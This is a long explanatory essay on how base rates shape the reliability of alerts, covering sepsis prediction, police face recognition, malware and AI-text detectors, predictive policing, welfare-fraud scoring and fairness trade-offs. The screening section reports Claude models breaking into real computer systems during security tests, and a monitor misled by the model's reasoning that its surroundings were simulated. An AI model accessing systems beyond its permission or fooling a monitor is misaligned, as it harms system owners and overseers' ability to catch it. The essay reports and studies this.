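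In 2018 the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 6.6% of which involved sepsis, and published the results in 2021. According to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of the others. Only 12% of flagged patients therefore had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

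The low base rate partly explains the low positive predictive value. If half the patients had had sepsis, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have given a positive predictive value of 66%. But the model was also weak. At the real base rate, a false positive rate of 5% would have raised the positive predictive value to 32%. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, whereas the Michigan team measured 0.63, and a different base rate cannot cause that gap.

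The Michigan researchers attribute it to the way Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore appear accurate by detecting that doctors were already treating the patient. HealthITAnalytics reported that when researchers later restricted the data to the period before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, which is close to chance.

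Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the model, covering 11 sites, and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites belong to one hospital network. At the two where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, the AUCs were only 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, where 4% to 8% of patients had sepsis, they ranged from 0.60 to 0.72. A likely reason is that hospitals with many septic patients also treat many people who are gravely ill for other reasons and resemble septic patients more than a typical patient does.

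### What the second version achieved

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees and trains further on each hospital's own records. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The table gives the new version's results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of the septic patients.

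| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

On the same visits, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Both versions scored the same patients, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the improvement.

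The base rate explains part of the difference between sites. Oregon's positive predictive value was twice Michigan's. If sepsis had been as common at Michigan as at Oregon, and Michigan's false positive rate had stayed the same, Michigan's positive predictive value would have risen from 13% to 19%, about half of the way to Oregon's. Changing the false positive rate first raises the base rate's share to about 60%, so the split is approximate. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alerts were more often right because its false positive rate was much lower.

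The sites also needed very different thresholds. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory needed 37 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or raise many more alerts. MetroHealth had the least sepsis but the second-highest threshold, 35. If local training had taught each model only how common sepsis was, MetroHealth's threshold would have been the lowest.

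These figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using their scores. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases there.

The base rate also depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. Few patients develop sepsis in any given four hours, even if many do at some point in their stay. A quarter of Emory's flags were correct when counted per visit. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 4% were correct. With a 12-hour window, staff at the four sites would have had to examine between 21 and 35 alerts for each true case. A hospital that looks only at the per-visit figure will underestimate how many false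 alerts its nurses see.

### Easier and harder patients

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at a group of Massachusetts hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. Their results for emergency patients, whom nurses sort by urgency on arrival, show how the base rate and the mix of patients change together. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. For a model that scores patients at random, this area equals the base rate.

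| Urgency on arrival | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The model ranked cases best among the least urgent patients, but its alerts were also least reliable in that group. The AUC was high because someone with a sprained ankle is easy to tell from someone with sepsis. The alerts were unreliable because only 30 of the 25,534 patients had sepsis. On the last measure, the area was largest among the most urgent patients because sepsis was so common, although it was only about twice what random scoring would achieve.

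Comparing the small hospitals in the group with the academic ones comes closer to isolating the effect of the base rate. In the small hospitals, which US regulations class as "critical access", 0.9% of visits involved sepsis, compared with 3.9% in the academic hospitals. The AUC was almost the same, 0.89 against 0.88, but the precision-recall area was about half as large, 0.12 against 0.25. A difference mainly in the base rate would produce this pattern. The evidence is limited, because the small hospitals had only 102 cases and similar AUCs do not prove that the patients were similar.

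At one threshold, the model flagged 82.4% of the patients with sepsis in the whole group and 19.3% of those without it. If those rates held at every hospital, 15% of alerts would be correct at the academic hospitals and 4% at the small ones.

The base rate changed with the definition of sepsis, even for the same patients and scores. It was 2.9% under a definition common in research, 2.0% under one for public health surveillance and 1.2% under one for judging hospital quality. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.24, 0.11 and 0.16 respectively. It was smaller under the surveillance definition than under the quality definition, even though sepsis was more common, because the model separated cases from non-cases less well (an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.94).

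Some sepsis models have kept their ranking ability in a new setting. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency visits at another health system and measured AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. False alarms could still be more or less frequent there than at Duke.

### Alerts that increase while the disease does not

A model can also become less reliable in the hospital where it was developed. For *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals, then tested them on records from later years. This simulated several years of use, though no clinician saw the alerts.

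At first the models overestimated risk. The developers had discarded patients without the condition until there were five for every patient who had it, which raised the training base rate for sepsis to 16.7%. At one general community hospital, the real rate was about 1.5%. By Bayes' theorem, this difference alone would make the predicted odds there about 13 times too high. The developers corrected the predictions with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to convert a model's scores into probabilities. The corrected predictions matched the observed rates much better.

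The later change at the community hospital had a different cause.

| Sepsis model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, so the base rate explains none of the increase in alerts. If the model had caught every case, 14% of its alerts would have been correct in 2018 and just under 10% in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that alerts increased because patient records grew longer and contained more measurements each year. Alerts for kidney injury rose by 4.2 percentage points while the condition became 3.1 points more common, so the base rate could explain up to three-quarters of that increase.

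An automatic estimate of the base rate could have made the sepsis problem worse. Suppose the model's sensitivity was 90%, which implies a false positive rate of 10.5% in 2018. With the adjusted count described earlier, the extra alerts in 2021 would have registered as extra cases and produced an estimated sepsis rate of about 8%, five times the true rate.

At the second hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the share of patients with sepsis alerts stayed at about 12.5% to 13%. The drift at the first hospital did not clearly make the models less useful. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues weighed the benefit of catching cases against the harm of false alarms at the thresholds of interest and found no significant change from year to year.

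### Overprediction at an unchanged base rate

In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. They trained it on patients from a hospital in Nanjing, then tested it on other patients from that hospital and on patients from a second hospital.

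| Measure | Test patients, first hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose cancer stopped responding | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 40% |

The model ranked patients equally well at both hospitals, but its risk estimates were too low at the first and too high at the second. The base rate was nearly the same at both hospitals and close to the training rate of 15.1%. Adjusting for the difference between the second hospital's base rate and the training rate would only lower a prediction of 24.1% there to 23.7%.

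The positive predictive value fell by half, and the difference in base rates explains almost none of that either. If the model had kept its sensitivity and false positive rate from the first hospital, its positive predictive value at the second hospital's base rate would have been 81%. The actual value was 41 points lower, and that gap must come from differences in the model's error rates between the two hospitals.

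The patients also differed in their risk factors. A mutation that strongly raises the model's predicted risk was present in 7.5% of the training patients but 23.8% of those at the second hospital. More of the second hospital's patients were also over 55, another strong predictor in the model. Either these features predict the outcome less well at the second hospital, or some of the predicted events had not happened yet. Among patients whose cancer still responded to treatment, the typical follow-up was 33 months at the first hospital and only 16 at the second.

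The model's predictions were also too extreme at both hospitals, a common fault in flexible models that learn from few cases. It was trained on only 32 events, and the two test groups had 14 and 18, so the size of the miscalibration is uncertain.

### Faces in a crowd

Police forces use face recognition to compare people who pass a camera with photographs on a watchlist. When Cardiff hosted the final of football's Champions League in 2017, South Wales Police's system flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of the matches were wrong, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, so 7% were right. If the cameras scanned each of the roughly 170,000 people in the city once, the false positive rate was about 1.4%.

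Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* attributes this result to the low base rate and argues that the software was not broken. The police blamed poor photographs from other agencies and their own lack of experience with the system.

Figures from London suggest that a low base rate was necessary but not sufficient for almost all of Cardiff's alerts to be wrong. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and had 10 false alerts. At that false positive rate, a crowd of 170,000 would produce less than one false alert on average. South West Londoner puts the false share of London's alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. If 10 false alerts are 0.56% of the total, there were about 1,800 alerts, or 6 for every 10,000 faces. Cardiff had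 about 10 correct matches for every 10,000 people. Watchlisted people were therefore rare in both crowds, even though almost all of London's alerts were correct.

The base rate matters more in a trial by the British Transport Police, which scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations. The trial produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. At the Metropolitan Police's false positive rate, scanning that many faces would also produce about one false alert, so the system seems to have been equally specific. But at the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, the trial should have produced about 200 correct alerts. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations, or the cameras missed them.

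A correct match may be someone the police do not want to arrest. London's watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions, such as some sex offenders, and Big Brother Watch told the BBC that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. The positive predictive value is very high for recognising people on the list but much lower for finding people to arrest.

Eight of London's 10 false alerts involved Black people. The police called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the numbers were small. Judging whether the system errs more often for one group also requires knowing how many people from each group walked past the cameras.

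### Intrusions, malware and AI-written text

Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 1999, when Stefan Axelsson analysed intrusion detection, in which software searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a network that records a million events a day, of which about 20 belong to attacks. Software that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be right. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such software can be.

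For at least half of a detector's flags to be right, its false positive rate must be about as low as the base rate, or lower. This makes balanced test data a poor guide for detectors of rare things, such as malicious files or software flaws. Suppose a company tests a malware scanner on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files. The scanner catches 990 of the malicious files and raises no false alarms, so its measured positive predictive value is 100%. But a scanner with a true false positive rate of 0.3% could also raise no false alarms in 1,000 harmless files. On computers where one file in 10,000 is malicious, only about 3% of that scanner's alarms would be correct. To check that the false positive rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need to test tens of thousands of harmless files.

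Detectors of AI-written text have a further difficulty because teachers rarely know how many of their students use AI. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value | AI share of essays that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.1% |
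| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 97% | 4.1% |

A flag is wrong about half the time in the first row but is strong evidence of AI use in the last. If AI use is becoming more common, a detector's flags will become more reliable over time and its passes less reliable. A university that assumes the 30% figure for a class where hardly anyone uses AI will accuse about as many honest students as dishonest ones.

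### Screening in stages

*The paradoxical math of false alarms* also cites security expert Bruce Schneier's estimate that data mining for terrorist plots would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat, and concludes that any such search will fail. That conclusion is fair for a single test with an ordinary false positive rate, but searchers can do better by using a quick test first and a more careful one on the cases it flags.

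In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The transcripts recorded what its models had done in tests, training and other work. Anthropic first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

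The four incidents comprised seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, the base rate was about 1 in 69 million. The first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts but none from the known incidents, which raised the base rate among the rest to about 1 in 1.3 million. If the second stage wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have to check about 9,200 false alarms, compared with about 481,000 without the first stage.

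This calculation assumes that the second stage makes no more errors on the transcripts it receives than it would on a random sample. It will probably make more, because harmless transcripts that mention real network addresses look more like incidents than most other harmless transcripts do.

Each stage can also miss cases, and later stages can't recover what the first one discards. If two stages each catch 95% of the cases that reach them, together they catch about 90%. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident, which was in an overlooked set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

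Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the search found the others. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. A reviewing model can also be misled. Anthropic tested a separate monitor on the most serious incident, in which the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

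### Ignoring alerts and trusting them too much

False alarms can lead people to stop using a system. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a hospital that switched off its sepsis model when alerts more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts, such as those within eight hours of the first. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

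The opposite mistake is to treat an alert as proof. In February 2024 London's system wrongly matched a man named Shaun Thompson with someone on a watchlist. South West Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. Suppose the officers had good reason to think that 99% of alerts were right, and that a wrongly matched person is a thousand times as likely to have such documents as the person on the list. Seeing the documents would then lower the chance that the match was correct from 99% to 9%.

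Most of the recorded encounters ended better. Police in Cardiff said they had arrested no one by mistake, despite 2,297 wrong matches. In London, officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. These cases do not show how often staff ignore or over-trust alerts in general.

Both mistakes are easy to make when nobody tells users the positive predictive value. A nurse who hears only that a model has an AUC of 0.90 may think each alert is 90% likely to be correct and press for antibiotics for patients who do not need them.

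Experience with alerts may correct that impression but can also mislead. If 4% of alerts are right and each is independent of the others, there is a 44% chance that a nurse's first 20 alerts will all be false. The nurse could reasonably decide that the model is useless, even though sepsis may be several times as likely after an alert as after an average score. In London, where 99.4% of alerts are right, an officer has a better than even chance of seeing 100 alerts without a false one, and may be unprepared when a false one occurs.

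A more useful message would give both the predictive value and the base rate. At Michigan, for example, it could show that 13 of every 100 patients with an alert develop sepsis, compared with 4 of every 100 patients overall. A nurse could conclude that an alert justifies a quick check but not immediate treatment. The right response also depends on the consequences of acting on a false alarm and of ignoring a real one. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most fire alarms are false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could kill them.

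### What would isolate the base rate

In each of these deployments, other factors varied along with the base rate. The hospitals with higher rates of sepsis also had sicker patients, and the face recognition trials used different cameras, photographs and watchlists. The police also know whom their systems flagged, but not how many people on the watchlist walked past without being flagged, so they cannot calculate the sensitivity or the true base rate.

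Alerts can also affect the records that researchers use to judge them. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient with signs of organ failure, the alert could be counted as correct because of the treatment it prompted. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals installed the new version, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

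Researchers could reweight one hospital's patients so that sepsis was as common as at the other, as in the resampling experiments described earlier, and then compare the positive predictive values again. Any remaining gap would have to come from differences in sensitivity or the false positive rate. Repeating the comparison within each level of urgency would show how much of that gap came from the mix of patients.

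Reweighting still would not show whether a model had carried over a wrong base rate from its training data. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues trained the new version on local records before using it, so the results do not show how it would have performed without local training. A hospital could test for a carried-over base rate by training two versions on the same records, one with the original share of sepsis cases and one with a balanced share, and running both on the same patients without showing anyone the scores.

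## When the records themselves misstate the base rate

In the hospital studies of Epic's sepsis model, a patient counted as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture, so untested patients counted as free of sepsis. Many other records have the same flaw. Police data include a crime only if someone reported it or an officer came across it, and a welfare office learns of fraud only when it investigates. Models trained on such records predict arrests, successful investigations and positive tests rather than the underlying crimes, frauds and diseases.

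Some outcomes are recorded only for people who received a particular decision, and researchers call these selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates them with bail. A court wants to know whether a defendant would commit another crime if released, but it can find out only about defendants whom a judge released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school admissions and hiring as further examples. A lender knows that it has no repayment history for the people it refused, but the gap is harder to notice when the records count everyone who wasn't checked as a negative. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) uses the term disparate censorship for cases where untested people are counted as negatives and some groups are tested less than others.

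### Two groups with the same true rate

Suppose an office checks people from two groups at random, and every check gives the right answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| People checked | 400 | 200 |
| Cases found | 40 | 20 |
| Recorded rate | 4% | 2% |

The true rate is 10% in both groups, but the recorded rate is twice as high in group A because the office checked twice as many people there. A model that knows only a person's group will learn to predict 4% for A and 2% for B. On new records collected in the same way, these predictions are perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.59. Measured against the true cases, both predictions are far too low and the AUC is 0.50, no better than chance. Training on more records of the same kind would only make the model's estimates of the wrong rates more precise.

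If the office also kept a list of everyone it checked, it could divide 40 by 400 and 20 by 200 and get the correct 10% for both groups. This works only because the checks were random. Inspectors usually check the people they find most suspicious, and the share of cases is higher among those people than in the group as a whole.

Without any assumption about the unchecked people, the records only set limits on the true rate. In group A, it could be as low as 4%, if none of the 600 unchecked people is a case, or as high as 64%, if all of them are. In group B, the limits are 2% and 82%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the risk of extreme losses. It also ranks which outcomes to collect next by how much each would narrow the range relative to its cost.

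Unequal checking can also exaggerate a real difference. If the true rates were 12% and 8%, the same checks would produce recorded rates of 4.8% and 1.6%, turning a ratio of 1.5 into a ratio of 3. Determining whether the true rates differ at all requires information from outside the records.

### Predictions that direct the next checks

Suppose the office now divides its 600 checks in proportion to the cases it has recorded. It again makes 400 checks in group A and finds 40 cases, and makes 200 in group B and finds 20, so the new data seem to confirm the old. If it instead makes all 600 checks in the group with the higher predicted rate, it will find 60 cases in group A and none in group B.

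Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop as an urn of red and black balls, with each colour representing the recorded crimes in one of two areas. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, and the only police officer visits the area that its colour represents. The ball is then put back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

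If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol with probability 1. With rates of 10% and 11%, for example, the second area ends up with all the patrols when it should get about 52% of them.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, which can take a very long time. Suppose each area starts with 100 balls. Ignoring chance, the second area would have twice as many balls as the first only once the first had more than 100,000. With rates of 10% and 20%, the second area would reach the correct ratio of two to one when the first had 200 balls, and would then go past it. So although the theorem proves that the loop eventually gives the wrong result, a police force with two similar areas might not notice for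 decades.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the program drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other area. The remaining crimes are in proportion to the true rates. Crimes that residents report need no such filter, because they don't depend on where officers go. Adding them to the data without this correction reduces the error but does not remove it.

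### Policing simulations and what they leave out

The best-known test of this idea with real police data is *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. To measure crime without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population of Oakland, California. The survey implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mainly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

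Lum and Isaac then gave the police data to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions, and had it choose areas to patrol on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, they assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the chosen areas and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's predictions for those areas then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

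Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data. The area with the most records had 609 incidents, 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen area, but its estimated daily drug use was only 1.6 times as high. An accurate system would have sent 61% of patrols there. The urn model sent every patrol there without the repair and settled near 61% with it. The share sent by PredPol's algorithm varied widely from run to run without the repair and stayed around 61%, with some variation, when the repair was added.

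These results depend on how well a national survey describes one city, and on the assumption that people use drugs where they live. As The Markup (2021) noted, Lum and Isaac did not have predictions from any system a police force was using. Drug crime also suits the argument unusually well, because drug users seldom report themselves and police mostly record the offences they go looking for.

A field trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out that the trial did not examine the effects of long-term use. It also compared the algorithm with analysts, so a bias they shared would not have appeared as a difference.

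Semsar and colleagues made a similar comparison by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than the older method of patrolling known hot spots. Both methods developed feedback loops, but bias grew faster with predictive policing, so predictive policing might do worse over a longer period. In some simulations the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland, because the direction depends on what a city's records contain.

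Crime rates based on victims' reports instead of arrests can still be inaccurate. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others, in which models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

Officers now also use predictions to decide which individual drivers to stop. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that searches licence plate reader records for "suspicious" journeys and marks vehicles for officers to pull over. If the agency used only the results of those stops to judge or retrain the program, it would learn nothing about smugglers whose journeys looked ordinary.

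### Patients whom nobody tested

Hospitals test some groups of patients more than others even when the patients seem alike. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) paired Black and White emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. These are the results from the Boston hospital.

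| Test | White patients tested | Black patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, for infections | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, for heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan hospital had similar gaps. If serious infections were equally common in both groups and every culture were equally likely to find one, the recorded rate in Boston would be about 8% lower for Black patients than White patients. That gap is much smaller than the twofold gap in the invented example, and it would be smaller still if the extra cultures went to patients with weaker signs of infection. White patients were tested for troponin less often than Black patients, so a model of heart damage could understate the risk for White patients.

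Chang and colleagues could not measure the effect on a model's accuracy because nobody knows which untested patients were ill. Chang and Wiens therefore simulated the problem by relabelling some of the ill patients in sepsis data as untested and healthy, then training models on the altered records. Their method uses details such as vital signs to estimate how likely each untested patient is to be ill, and trains the model on those estimates instead of assuming that the patient is healthy. According to TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI*, the corrected model separated patients with and without sepsis in roughly 60% of cases, about as well as a model trained on unaltered data, while the uncorrected model did markedly worse.

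The experiment shows that the method can undo a known distortion. In a real hospital, doctors may order tests because of something they see but do not record, such as how ill a patient looks. Estimates based on the recorded details could then be wrong, and the records would not show it.

### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used an algorithm to score welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes describe the algorithm as biased by race and gender, with migrant mothers in deprived areas most affected. The city told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

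Amsterdam tried to do better and gave journalists its code and documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the project, Smart Check, from training to cancellation. The model scored welfare applications on 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background, and applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

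The training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", a judgment the city admitted was subjective, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If 7% were the true rate and the training data differed from the population only in class frequencies, the correction formula would turn the threshold of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. Both conditions are doubtful, because 7% is the rate at which staff flagged people, and the investigated cases were not a random sample of any group.

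The first version wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants without Dutch citizenship than of Dutch applicants. In response, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the remaining cases. On test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups.

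From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but they mostly increased, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem than before. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

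Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect from the high base rate in the training data. It notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting had balanced errors in one set of labelled applications, but nothing guaranteed that the balance would hold for new applicants.

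Britain is now trying something similar. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The month before, in an answer published by UK Parliament as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said that it did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and put benefit fraud at 2.2%. That figure is not the new model's base rate, because the reviews look for incorrect claims, which include honest mistakes and underpayments, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

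### When fair scores conflict

Correct records would not settle every dispute about fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for a risk score that a court or hospital applies to two groups:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.30 are true cases in both.
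- True cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Non-cases have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The argument is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its true cases and x that of its non-cases. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

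p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which is the same as p × (1 + x − y) = x. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Two different values of p can then satisfy the equation only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

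Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no flags, using the formula

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where PPV is the positive predictive value. She applied it to COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants' risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The company replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both statements were true. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If 60% of flags are correct in both groups and the sensitivity is 60% in both, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

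A developer could make the error rates equal by using a different threshold for each group, but a flag would then be more reliable in one group than in the other. Which kind of unfairness is worse depends on what happens to the people flagged, not on the theorems. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly flagged, because an unjustified investigation can be distressing.

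The results for Amsterdam's original model show how much the choice matters. The first row of the table follows from figures Lighthouse Reports published.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled worth investigating | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants as measured by the false positive rate, but unfair to Dutch applicants as measured by the share of flags that were wrong. The gap in the share of wrong flags grew after the reweighting. But the top row contains investigators' labels. If investigators labelled non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference in base rates was not real, and neither was part of the conflict between the two measures.

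Errors in the records can make a fair program look unfair. Suppose 51% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and in both groups a program flags 60% of those who reoffend and 40% of those who don't. The police catch every reoffender in group A but only 39 of every 51 in group B, and being flagged doesn't change a reoffender's chance of being caught.

| | Group A, truth and records | Group B, truth | Group B, records |
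|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 51% | 39% |
| Flags that are correct | 61% | 61% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 44% |

An auditor with only the records would conclude that the program overstated the risk in group B. Lowering that group's scores would improve the audit figures but introduce a real bias against group A. Chouldechova warns that this could happen with COMPAS, because American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, and nobody knows whether they catch reoffenders from each group equally often.

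*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies which combinations of fairness and accuracy are achievable when outcomes are recorded selectively. Exact answers require assuming that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to have their outcome observed whatever that outcome is, and that everyone has some chance of being observed. If a judge decides partly on information missing from the data, the records may give only a range of possible answers.

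### Checks that do not follow the predictions

The most direct remedy is to check some people at random. In the two-group example, checking a random 500 of the 1,000 people in each group would usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the true 10%, whatever the old records contained. But most of these checks find nothing, and innocent people have to undergo them. If fraud occurs in one claim in a thousand, even 1,000 checks would find only about one case.

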